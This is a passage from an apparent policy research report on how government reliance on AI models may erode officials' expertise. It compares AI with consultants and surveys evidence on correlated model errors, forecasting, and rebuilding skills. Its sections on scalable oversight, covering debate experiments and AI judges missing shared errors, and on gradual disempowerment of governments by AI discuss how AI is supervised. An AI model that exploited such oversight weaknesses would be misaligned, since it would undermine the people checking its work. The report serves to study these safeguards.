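Officials also need expertise to make good use of the time that AI saves. They could spend it visiting hospitals, but without basic knowledge they would not know where to look or how to interpret what staff said. In Computer Weekly's *Technology is changing and so should the civil service*, Urban adds that officials would develop expertise more easily if they changed subjects less often. Some of the shortage therefore comes from how the civil service manages careers and would exist without AI.

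Urban's account of what models cannot do is partly out of date. He wrote that they tended to give standard answers, struggled to produce new ideas and often lacked information about recent developments. Current models can search for new documents and are much better at original work. They still lack facts that nobody has written down, such as which hospitals are gaming the figures. An official can tell the model such a fact only after someone has discovered it.

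As models improve, officials will also have fewer mistakes to correct, which will make their knowledge less valuable day to day. That knowledge may still matter a great deal on the rare occasions when the model is wrong. Bainbridge's warning about reliable machines would then apply, because officials would have had little practice at stepping in.

Whether AI makes expertise harder to acquire depends on how officials use it. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. A junior official who did the same could learn more about hospitals from writing a paper on them, but one who also had the model read the evidence would probably learn less.

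### Judging work that one could not produce

The erosion argument also assumes that officials who can no longer produce an analysis can no longer judge one. Critics judge films they could not direct, and editors improve books they could not write, but both have plenty of practice at judging. An editor may have read hundreds of manuscripts and seen how readers received them. An official who reviews AI-written papers every day gets similar practice but much less feedback, because people may not know for years, or ever, whether a new way of paying hospitals worked.

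Most of the medical evidence does not distinguish the skill of producing work from the skill of judging it. A radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a mammogram uses much the same skill as one who reads it alone. The earlier finding that experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions therefore does not show that an official must be able to write a policy paper to judge one.

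Shen and Tamkin's trial is more useful here because its quiz tested skills that a programmer needs to check code written by AI. People had to find errors, work out what a piece of code did, and understand the ideas behind the library, but they did not have to write code. The gap between the two groups was largest on finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and learned from having to fix them.

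Two participants in the trial had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They averaged 86% on the quiz, compared with 39% for the four who only pasted in the AI's code. These groups are too small to prove much, but the difference suggests that people can learn to judge work by studying it closely. The participants were also learning something new, so the trial cannot show whether an expert who stops producing work gradually loses the ability to judge it.

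The answer for policy officials probably varies between the parts of an analysis. The table applies the distinction to the paper on hospital payments.

| Part of the paper | What a reviewer needs to judge it |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic and citations | Time, care and access to the sources |
| Trade-offs that the paper states openly | A clear idea of what the minister wants |
| The forecast of waiting times | Enough knowledge of modelling to question the assumptions |
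| How hospitals will react | Experience of hospitals |
| Options and problems that the paper leaves out | The ability to think of them independently |

Officials could check the paper's arithmetic and citations without being able to write it. Judging how hospitals would react takes knowledge but not necessarily skill in policy analysis, and a former ward manager might spot the missing nurses at once. Omitted options are the hardest to judge because finding them, like finding the missing precedent in a legal brief, means redoing much of the work. A department that stopped doing its own analysis might therefore get worse at noticing what a paper leaves out, even if it could still check the paper's contents well.

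An agency's managers might not notice its staff losing skills. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* notes that a policy memo used to be evidence that its author understood the alternatives. When AI can write the memo, a manager can no longer tell from a junior official's memos whether the official is learning. The manager would have to ask the official to defend the recommendation in person or to write one without AI.

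No published study appears to have tested policy officials' skills before they adopted AI and again several years later. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed AI users through three surveys and interprets some of their answers as signs of declining skill, but it measured their confidence in solving problems and checking answers. That is a poor substitute for testing skill, because confidence can stay high while skill declines, as graduate students note in LSE's *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, written after discussions with Bank of England staff. The students also found that few public bodies seem to monitor whether staff are losing existing skills.

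An experiment with patent lawyers may be a better model for such a study. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, an entry in a register of social science trials, describes an experiment in which junior and expert lawyers draft patent sections and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI. They repeat the tasks three months later, and independent raters score the results without knowing who used AI. Researchers could give policy officials similar tasks over several years to see whether the ability to criticise a paper outlasts the ability to write one. They would have to supervise the unaided tests closely, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

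## How far the comparison with consultants holds for AI

Most of the long-run evidence about dependence on outside advice comes from consultants and contractors. How far it applies to AI depends on why departments came to depend on them. If the main cause was that firms sought repeat business, the evidence may overstate the danger from an adviser that earns no fees. If the main cause was that staff stopped practising their skills, AI could do more damage than consultants did, because it can take over far more of their daily work.

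| Feature | Management consultants | AI models | Likely effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more question | A new contract, often a tender | Almost nothing under a flat licence | Deeper dependence |
| Reach | Selected projects | Every desk, including the tasks that train juniors | Deeper |
| Shared errors | Different teams make different mistakes | Many departments may share one model's mistakes | Deeper |
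| Choice of supplier | Many firms, large and small | A few developers | Deeper |
| Second opinion | Weeks or months, and a second fee | A minute | Shallower, if the models err differently |
| Explanation | As much as the contract covers | As much as the official asks for | Shallower, if officials ask |
| Interest in repeat work | The firm earns fees from the next project | The model earns nothing, but its vendor profits from use | Uncertain |
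| Taking work back | The firm loses business | Staff can use the model to do work they now buy | Shallower |

### Cheap questions at every desk

The Finnish officials who split contracts to avoid a tender still left a record of each payment, which is how researchers found them. But once a department has paid for AI licences, asking more questions adds nothing to the bill, so neither a finance ministry nor a later researcher could tell from the accounts how much of the department's analysis the model had done.

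Budgets still affect whether a department gets AI tools. In a survey of US federal agencies published by Google Cloud, 75% of respondents named budget constraints as an obstacle to adopting AI. Google now offers agencies its Gemini models at a discount. Once a department has the tools, a tight budget does little to limit how heavily staff rely on them, unless the department pays by the amount of use.

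The range of tasks AI can do is probably the strongest reason to expect governments to depend on it more deeply than on consultants. A consultancy that wrote the hospital payment study left the department's junior economists to summarise research, check tables and draft replies to hospitals. A language model can do those tasks too, and senior Australian officials were already using AI for minutes and first drafts that juniors had often written.

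But consultants usually took over whole projects, including the most interesting work. An official who builds the hospital estimate with a model's help still chooses the data, sees each step and has to defend the result to the minister. Losing a little practice in every task might do less harm than losing all practice in the hardest ones. No study has compared these two effects.

### One model beneath many departments

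If ten health ministries each hired a different team of consultants, at least one team would probably point out the need to recruit nurses. If all ten consulted the same AI model and its advice left this out, no ministry would reach a different conclusion that might prompt the others to reconsider. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared decision tool can look like the best choice to each user and still leave everyone worse off, because all the users fail on the same cases.

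Suppose ten ministries each have their own adviser, and each adviser is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. If all ten ministries switch to a single AI model that is wrong 3% of the time, each gets better advice. However, in 3% of cases all ten now make the same mistake, which would practically never happen with separate advisers.

A government may not know how many models it depends on. Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that Anthropic's Claude models run inside Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon products that are common across the US government. An agency that buys from all three may think it has three suppliers. Developers also use Claude to write software, and nobody can easily tell afterwards which programs it helped write.

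Goodwin and Salem describe AI as a second wave of outsourcing. The first wave replaced public employees with private ones, and the second replaces both with privately developed systems. They fear that the important policy choices will be made through decisions about how to buy and configure AI, which political appointees can dominate and the public has little say in. Career officials would also lose the position from which they can report or resist unlawful orders.

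Goodwin and Salem's evidence is strongest on how hard a supplier is to replace. Even when the government tried to drop Anthropic during the company's 2026 dispute with the Defense Department, it allowed six months for the change. The evidence is weaker on advice, because a department that can't remove a model from its computer systems could still employ economists who reject half of what the model recommends. An official can also put the same policy question to a rival developer's model straight away. Goodwin and Salem say that research consistently finds people trusting AI recommendations over human judgement, but in the Dutch experiments officials were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert.

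### What a second opinion is worth

Agreement between two models is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, comparing them may therefore reveal a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

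In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the outcomes of 568 events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If three advisers make errors of equal size with correlation r, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average from 3/(1+2r) independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.77, three advisers are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

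This figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. If three forecasters each reasonably gave an event a 30% chance and it occurred, all three would have the same large error even if they had worked independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that models can fail together on difficult questions without depending on each other. Spiro also used older models, including GPT-4o.

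Even a lower correlation makes a second opinion much less useful. In the earlier example, two independent advisers who agreed had a 94% chance of being right. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the chance would be 86%. Two opinions that agree would still be more reliable than one, and the second costs almost nothing.

Models from different companies can also leave out the same things. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked five models how 558 proposed US federal regulations should change, and compared their answers with comments from the public. All five agreed most often with government or industry commenters, and four agreed least often with labour unions. About 5% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of the public's. Fewer than 1% of claims from GPT-5 mini, one of the five models, drew on experience, compared with about 6%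 of the public's.

In the hospital example, a nurses' union would be among the first to say that there were too few nurses. If these results carried over, asking a second model might not produce that objection. Telling the models to write as particular groups, including labour unions, did little to remove the bias. But the benchmark measures how closely the models' comments resemble real ones, some of which may have been poor. The newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from 2025.

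### Explanations and fees

An official can ask a model to explain a payment formula ten times, each time more simply, and nobody will bill the department for extra hours or tell the official's superior. In the earlier experiment with fractions, people who asked AI for hints or explanations did better afterwards than people who asked for answers. A department could therefore learn from AI in a way it rarely could from a consultancy whose next contract depended on the client still needing help. It would have to give officials time to ask for explanations, since they are more likely to copy the answer when facing a deadline.

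Officials can also do the analysis first and then ask the model to criticise it. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests using models to question people's own interpretations and find possible biases. An economist who wrote the hospital forecast and then asked for objections would stay in practice and get criticism that a small team might not provide. Hiring consultants to criticise every paper would be far too expensive.

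An AI vendor has less financial reason than a consultancy to tilt its advice, because it usually earns the same whichever payment formula the minister chooses, whereas a consultancy may gain from a particular recommendation. But the vendor does gain when officials use its product more. Bhardwaj, in *Governments are rushing to embrace AI. They should think twice*, argues that AI firms become more indispensable, and harder to regulate, as governments build AI into public services. If a department asked a model whether to regulate the model's own developer, the advice would be subject to a conflict of interest much like a consultancy's.

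### Taking work back from consultants

When officials use a model to do work that a consultancy used to do, they lose no practice and get closer to the evidence. The British government presented its Humphrey tools partly as a way to cut spending on consultants. According to London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency*, analysing the replies to one public consultation took months and cost about £100,000. An official who sorts the replies with Consult can read the ones behind a surprising result, which a contractor's summary may not allow. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) compared a similar method with reports by human analysts and found that it recovered many of their main themes faster. It also found that the model's summaries were not always reliable, so someone would still need to read a sample of the replies.

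There is little sign yet that British departments are buying less advice because of AI. Ward-Brennan's *Why Labour can't kick Whitehall’s consultancy habit* (2026) reports that the government promised to cut spending on consultants but has increased it. Spending might have risen even faster without AI, so the increase doesn't show that the tools failed. But departments can also bring in AI and consultants together. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office gave Guidehouse Europe a £1.7 million contract to support its reform of the civil service. Civil Service World reported the contract under the headline *Cabinet Office signs up ‘AI-led’ professional services firm* (2026).

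### Falling behind without getting worse

When an adviser improves, officials can become less able to judge it even if they lose no skill. Suppose they review a hundred AI-written papers, ten of which are flawed. They catch the eight with flaws that a practised official can see, such as the missing nurses, and miss the two with flaws that nobody in the department could find.

The developer then releases a better model. Its hundred papers contain one visible flaw and one hidden flaw, and the same officials catch only the visible one. Their catch rate drops from 80% to 50%, although they know as much as before. The number of wrong decisions also halves, from two to one.

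Keeping officials in practice would help them keep catching visible flaws but not hidden ones. A department could tell which problem it has by keeping a set of old flawed papers and testing comparable officials on them every few years. If the results get worse, the officials' skills have declined. If the results stay the same but officials catch a smaller share of the errors planted in new papers, the AI has probably outpaced them.

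Forecasting is one of the few skills close to policy analysis for which researchers regularly compare AI with the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable and the institute had already acknowledged the problem.

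A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this difficulty because professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. AI is therefore about as good as the best human forecasters at ordinary questions, and probably better than most officials.

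A minister needs answers to conditional questions, such as how far waits would fall if the government paid hospitals per treatment. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander consulted in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person.

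Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes. If governments tend to adopt payment per treatment when they are also hiring nurses, waits may fall after the reform mainly because of the extra nurses. Nobody can observe the same hospitals in the same year under the old budgets, so such forecasts are hard to score. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows.

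*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the results of published studies in economics and social science. The models systematically failed when the true result was counter-intuitive, which is also when a minister has most to gain from analysis. Newer models may do better, but for now an official who knows how hospitals behave can probably still find mistakes in a model's policy advice, so it matters whether officials keep that knowledge.

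That could change quickly. Alexander notes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Better policy advice would also be harder to check than better mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, even one that no mathematician could have found, but no program can check a claim about how nurses will respond to a new payment formula.

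### When two AIs disagree

If officials cannot check a model, another model might do it for them. AI safety researchers study this as "scalable oversight", which means supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Researchers often compare it with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for a single answer.

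*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on non-experts. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, read the AI's arguments and chose again. One false statement implied that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

| Who judged, and how | Correct before | Correct after |
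|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people using weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, but the single adviser did not. Even after a debate, an individual judge did only a little better than the 50% expected by chance. The test was also harsh on the single adviser, because it argued for the false statement as often as for the true one, and a real AI adviser would be right much more often.

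Letting a third AI decide was less dependable. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy but seemed to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's, though that could be chance. An AI judge also has trouble spotting errors it shares. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it could not recognise the right answer to a question it had got wrong.

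An official may not need to settle the whole disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which AI systems work together to reduce a dispute to a simpler point that a weaker judge can check. If one model predicts that hospital waits will fall by a tenth and another predicts no change, the difference might depend on whether hospitals can fill 2,000 nursing posts. An official could check that by phoning the hospitals. If it depended on how surgeons would respond to a new incentive, the official would still be unable to judge which prediction was right.

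Repeated checks can work well even when each one is weak. Suppose a false claim gets past an official's check 40% of the time, because either the check misses it or the official does the check badly. It would get past three independent checks only about 6% of the time. However, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) warns that an AI's answers can influence which question the person asks next. If those answers lead the official towards questions that don't expose the false claim, the checks are no longer independent and the claim will get through more than 6% of the time.

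Debate has other limits as a safeguard for ministries. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier research comparing four oversight games found that debate worked best, but that every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debate can reach the correct verdict while the choice of true facts still shapes how the judge understands the evidence. A minister might correctly conclude that waits would fall, but come away thinking that only waits mattered. The debate is also unlikely to cover the nurses if both models overlook them.

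A disagreement that nobody can settle is still useful to a minister, because it suggests that the forecast is uncertain. The minister could try payment per treatment in ten hospitals before introducing it everywhere. A trial takes time and some political patience, but much less expertise than deciding which model is right.

### Politicians who decide in name

*Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates that people who review AI decisions may depend on more AI to do so. It argues more broadly that governments serve their citizens partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff the administration and fight wars. It compares a future government run largely by AI with states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. Politicians would still officially make the decisions, but neither they nor voters would have much influence over the results, even if no AI system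 sought power.

On this view, the comparison leaves out the fact that consultants are people, and usually citizens of the countries they advise. They can refuse an assignment, complain to a journalist or, as in the French inquiry, testify under oath. An AI model may decline some requests, but it cannot vote and does not live in the country it advises.

The paper also argues that people and employers will invest less in skills they expect AI to take over, even before it does. The fear of being replaced by consultants never gave young people much reason to avoid economics. With AI, a health department might stop recruiting economists in 2027 because it expects models to do their work by 2030, and then have too few if the forecast is wrong.

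These arguments are about a possible future, and wider access to AI could offset some of the risk. Opposition parties, journalists and patients' groups can use the same cheap AI, and many of them could never afford consultants. If they use it to criticise the minister's hospital plan, the minister gets some of the rival advice that Weber thought protected rulers from their own experts. That protection would be weaker if everyone used the same few models.

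Voters might also object to the dependence. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* describes an experiment in which about 1,200 people in Britain read short accounts of tax, welfare and bail decisions made with or without AI. An account that mentioned only AI's benefits raised trust in government but also made people feel they had less control. When the account added that AI could erode the government's own abilities, 82% of readers felt a loss of control, compared with 45% of those who read about human officials.

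The researchers call the possible pattern "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency could lead to wider use and then to a loss of public support. Their experiment measures how people react to being told about erosion, so it isn't evidence that erosion is happening. It suggests that voters would care if they found out, but a department that was losing its ability to judge advice might not realize it.

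### The cost of waiting

Keeping AI out of government would not necessarily keep officials in control. *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that a government that adopts AI slowly may be unable to keep up with the companies it regulates and with lobbyists who use AI. In the hospital example, a private hospital group could use AI to search for every way to earn more from the payment formula, and officials working without AI might take years to notice.

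Forethought also fears that slow adoption now would lead to rushed adoption later. After a crisis or a visible failure, agencies might install powerful systems without time to test them, train staff or develop tools of their own. British departments rushed in a similar way when they trebled their spending on consultants in two years to prepare for leaving the European Union. A department with no AI expertise would probably also have to hire outsiders to choose its AI.

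US federal adoption of AI has accelerated since Forethought published its paper, according to Brookings in April 2026, though a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of it. The worry that government will fall behind in adopting AI therefore applies more to small agencies, which also have the fewest specialists to lose.

Forethought concedes that heavier reliance on AI could weaken the government's oversight of AI companies, and that whoever controls the systems might use them to influence policy. It argues from what could happen and does not compare governments that adopted AI quickly with those that waited. Even if it is right about how quickly governments should adopt AI, a department still has to decide which work its staff should keep doing themselves. The health department could give every economist the best available model this year and still require them to write their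 own forecast before seeing the model's.

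## What attempts to keep or rebuild expertise have achieved

US procurement law has long barred federal agencies from hiring contractors to perform "inherently governmental functions", which a 1998 law defines as work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. Examples are commanding troops, controlling prosecutions and deciding an agency's policy.

The ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions mostly protects officials' nominal authority. *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), a policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy to federal agencies, uses a definition of these functions that normally leaves out gathering information and giving advice or recommendations. A consultancy could write an entire hospital payment study as long as an official made the decision.

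The letter does set a limit on advice, which bears on the fourth link, from being unable to judge advice to being unable to refuse it. A contractor's work exceeds that limit if it is so extensive, or so close to the agency's final product, that it would "effectively preempt" the officials' decision. To avoid this, an agency needs enough trained staff to evaluate the work independently. It should also consider whether those staff would have enough time for their approval to be meaningful.

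The letter also introduced a category of "critical functions", which is work that an agency needs to carry out its mission and stay in control of it. Contractors may do this work, but the agency must employ enough people who can understand its needs, formulate alternatives and keep critical operations going if a contractor fails. Agencies must also give their own employees enough work to build skills and retain knowledge. This provision addresses the first two links directly, since it assumes that people stay able to do the work by doing it. An agency that finds it is too dependent on contractors has to plan to hire or train people, so the main cost is salaries.

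Agencies decide for themselves how much expertise is enough, and nobody can enforce the policy letter in court. About 30,000 of the roughly 30,350 responses to the draft were copies of a form letter asking the government to extend the ban on contracting out to critical functions, but the final version left those functions open to contractors. No published study appears to have compared agencies that followed the policy letter closely with those that did not.

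Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old procurement regulation with the government's 2025 rewrite, shows that the ban survived in shorter wording. Both versions list analyses and "strategy options" for developing policy among the services that contractors may generally provide. Neither version's rules on inherently governmental functions include the duty to keep enough staff for critical functions, although the procurement office said in 2011 that it would work on changing the regulation to implement its letter. The part of the policy most relevant to lost expertise therefore seems to exist only as guidance.

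The wording may change again. The FAR Council (2026), which writes the procurement regulation, included this part in the rules it proposed in June 2026. It proposed a second set in September, and Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) lists a final set as still to come.

### Whether the American rules cover AI

The ban applies to contracts for services. If officials use an AI model themselves under a software licence, their department could argue that no contractor is performing the function.

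Some agencies have applied the idea to AI anyway. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a notice in which US Special Operations Command told bidders that it might use AI to summarise their proposals and identify strengths, weaknesses and risks. The command promised that its own personnel would perform all inherently governmental functions and make the final judgements. This promise has the same gap as the ban on contractors, because an official can make the final judgement after reading only the AI's list of weaknesses.

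In 2019 the US health department tested a neural network to identify which functions were inherently governmental. It was right 86% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *AI makes the call on inherently governmental functions* (2019). Procurement staff would have needed to know the rules well to spot the errors in the other 14%.

The law is stricter about awarding contracts. The choice of a winner must represent the responsible official's "independent judgment", and a losing bidder can challenge that choice in court. Tillipman, in *Abdicated Judgment*, imagines an overworked official who adopts a fifty-page AI evaluation after finding no obvious errors. Officials can question human evaluators about their reasoning, but a vendor's licence may stop an agency from examining how the vendor's tool weighed the bids. Tillipman wants tools that link each conclusion to the text of a bid and let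 officials revise or reject the conclusion.

This would give agencies a reason to keep staff who can explain a decision. But it is a legal argument, and Tillipman cites no ruling on an AI evaluation. A court also reads the written record, which AI can make longer and more polished without anyone in the agency understanding it better.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes SweetREX, an AI tool that the Department of Government Efficiency used at the US housing department to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. Staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with its recommendations. Such a rule pushes officials towards accepting AI advice, because even an expert with good objections has a reason to let small ones go. An agency could instead ask officials to explain in writing why they accepted a recommendation, which would take some time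 but give them practice at evaluating AI advice.

### How nuclear inspectors test an intelligent customer

Companies that run nuclear sites in Britain must be intelligent customers for any safety work they buy. Their licences also require them to keep enough competent staff and to control any reorganisation that might affect safety. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation for its inspectors, explains what this involves.

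The duty addresses the third and fourth links. An operator must understand the limits of a contractor's analysis and be able "to question and challenge" it, but need not be capable of doing the detailed analysis itself. The regulator of a very hazardous industry therefore accepts that people can judge some work they could not produce. This is a professional judgement, and the guide cites no experiment to support it.

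Operators must list the posts that carry this responsibility, plan for the loss of anyone who is the only person with a particular skill, and be able to justify how much they rely on contractors. They need not employ all their experts directly, because contractors who work inside the company under its training and procedures can count. But the guide describes direct employment as generally the most secure arrangement.

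Inspectors pick pieces of contracted work and ask the operator how it knew it needed outside help, how it wrote the specification, why it chose that contractor and how it decided the result was good enough. They also expect the operator's own staff to lead the presentation of the safety argument. Someone who has only skimmed a contractor's report would struggle to defend it under questioning.

ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) describes one such test at a power station under construction. Inspectors read documents and watched a committee consider exemptions from a radiation protection guide. They concluded that the company was challenging the proposals properly and gave it a green rating, which means no formal action. In a separate inspection there, ONR found that one sample of evidence about staff qualifications fell short. The company's own welding specialist then reviewed the matter and satisfied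 the inspector that there was no technical problem. ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026) also reports a green rating, for the site's intelligent-customer arrangements.

These reports do not mention inspectors testing whether staff would notice a flawed analysis. A green rating is decent evidence that qualified people take part in the decisions, but weak evidence of how many errors they catch. The duty's effect on safety is also hard to measure, because every licensed site in Britain has it.

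The regulator intends to apply the same framework to AI. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators and nuclear companies examined two proposals to analyse images with AI. They found no fundamental reason the existing rules could not cover the proposals, and some of the main lessons concerned skills and competence. An operator would presumably have to understand and challenge an AI system's results as it would a contractor's.

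### Testing a ministry the same way

An audit office could examine a health department in a similar way. It might pick the hospital payment paper and question the officials responsible, with no consultant or AI model in the room. The officials would have to explain why they rejected fixed budgets, which assumption mattered most to the forecast and what evidence would change their minds. If they had never considered whether hospitals could recruit enough nurses, the examiners would probably find out within a few questions. Each paper would take a few days of work, and the office would have to pay examiners who know the subject.

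The comparison has limits. Nuclear inspectors can take enforcement action, while audit offices can usually only publish criticism, which a minister may ignore. Engineers also agree on more standards than policy analysts do. Two good economists might disagree about a forecast, so an examiner would have to test whether officials understood the main objections, not whether they reached the right conclusion.

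Calling officials intelligent customers achieves little by itself. The Nimrod project team was supposed to be an intelligent customer, but it signed off reports it had not read carefully. A ministry would need regular checks of routine papers, because an inquiry after a disaster comes too late to keep officials in practice.

### Rebuilding in Australia and Britain

Australia has tried to reverse outsourcing on a large scale. The Labor government abolished the cap on permanent staff and, in 2023, set up an in-house unit, Australian Government Consulting, in the prime minister's department. The unit's initial budget was A$10.9 million over two years, compared with the A$20.8 billion spent on the government's external workforce in 2021–22. It could advise on some projects but could not replace the consulting industry.

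The larger effort is a framework under which public servants should normally do an agency's core work. For 2024–25, agencies set targets to bring A$527 million of this work in-house, about 2.5% of the earlier bill for the external workforce.

The Australian reforms are good evidence that a government can reverse the first link when the cause was a political decision. However, the targets measure money, so a department might meet them without rebuilding its analysts' skills. Recruiting experienced economists, some perhaps former consultants, could recover a skill within months, but moving call-centre work in-house could also meet the targets while leaving analysts as out of practice as before.

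The British government opened its Government Consulting Hub in 2021 to do consulting work for departments and oversee their use of outside firms, but closed it in 2023. *Governing public sector use of external management consultancy* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi, 2024) lists the hub among several British controls that did not last. The government also removed a cap on consultancy fees and reversed a ban on hiring the consultancy Bain. The researchers blame a lack of sustained political will and the difficulty of judging the quality of consulting. Managers often prefer firms they already know, and may follow purchasing rules only as a formality.

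Two years may have been too short for the hub to show much. In the earlier hypothetical example, ten years of little practice cut a department's skill to 0.48 of its original level, and two years of full practice would raise it only to about 0.58. The hub's closure suggests that ministers may lose interest before a slow recovery becomes visible, but it does not prove that lost expertise cannot be rebuilt.

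A central consulting team can also leave a ministry without enough expertise of its own. If three of the team's members spend two months on hospital payments and then leave for another ministry, the health department is almost as dependent as if it had hired a firm. But the knowledge stays within government, and officials could call the same people back without a tender. Permanent analysts inside each organisation may do more, which fits the finding that English hospital trusts with more internal-consulting managers bought less outside advice.

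Some cheaper ideas would make better use of the advice that governments still buy. Sturdy and colleagues discuss limits on repeat contracts with the same firm and proposals to publish consultants' reports so that other departments can use them. Publishing them would also let outside critics find errors, as they did in Deloitte's reports.

### Measures proposed for AI

Governments have tried few of the measures people suggest for AI, and apparently no one has published a test of how any of them affects officials' expertise. The table refers to the four links by number: doing less analysis (1), losing the skill (2), losing the ability to judge (3) and losing the power to refuse (4).

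| Measure | Links | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve some analysis for junior staff | 1, 2 | Proposal | Slower work |
| Apprenticeship under senior officials | 2 | Proposal | Senior officials' time |
| Postings to frontline services | 3 | Proposal | Months away from policy work |
| Form a view before asking the AI | 1, 3 | Trainers teach it to British officials | Part of the time that AI saves |
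| Periodic work without AI | 2 | Proposal for officials; pilots practise manual flying | Slower work, supervision |
| Plant errors and count how many staff catch | 3 | Researchers have done it with doctors; proposal for ministries | Reviewers' time and a skilled tester |
| Ask an independent second model | 4 | Researchers have tested how far models share errors | Almost nothing per question |
| Public teams that build AI tools | 4 | Britain and Singapore have done it | Engineers' salaries |

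The Institute for Government suggests starting with reserved tasks, because they fit the way departments already work, and piloting the more ambitious ideas. In its version of apprenticeship, senior officials would take responsibility for passing on knowledge, as law firm partners do with trainees. This would work best soon after a department adopts AI, while it still has senior people who learned the job without AI.

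Under the skill equation used earlier, a department that reserved a fifth of its analysis for staff working without AI would eventually keep only a fifth of its skill. To keep four-fifths, it would have to give up most of the time AI could save. But the equation treats all practice as equally useful, and a few difficult papers with careful criticism might teach a junior more than dozens of routine ones. Juniors also might not need to avoid AI entirely, since a chatbot that gave hints largely avoided the harm to pupils' learning.

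After a six-month frontline posting in a hospital, an official would probably notice the missing nurses but would not have learned how to model waiting times. Much of the benefit would be lost if the official moved to transport policy the following year. Urban (2025) adds in *Policy professionals may face a skills gap in AI-augmented future* that the civil service undervalues subject knowledge, which may give officials little reason to stay in one policy area.

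Some officials are already being taught to form a view before consulting AI. In *Generative AI rollout in government*, the former senior officials Kate Sturdy and Clare Dobson write that people on their courses increasingly start exercises by turning to AI. They advise them to think through a problem themselves, draft the minister's briefing unaided, and only then ask AI to test it or suggest alternatives. This should help officials notice when the AI leaves out an option they had already listed.

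Sturdy and Dobson, who make their living from coaching and training, report no measurements. The habit of working out an answer before consulting AI may also be the first thing officials drop when a briefing is due in an hour, and a manager can't tell from the finished paper whether they skipped it. Asking staff to save their first draft would help. People may also become attached to their own answer and reject good advice, as the West Point cadets often did.

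Aviation offers some evidence about working without automation. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. A year later, Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

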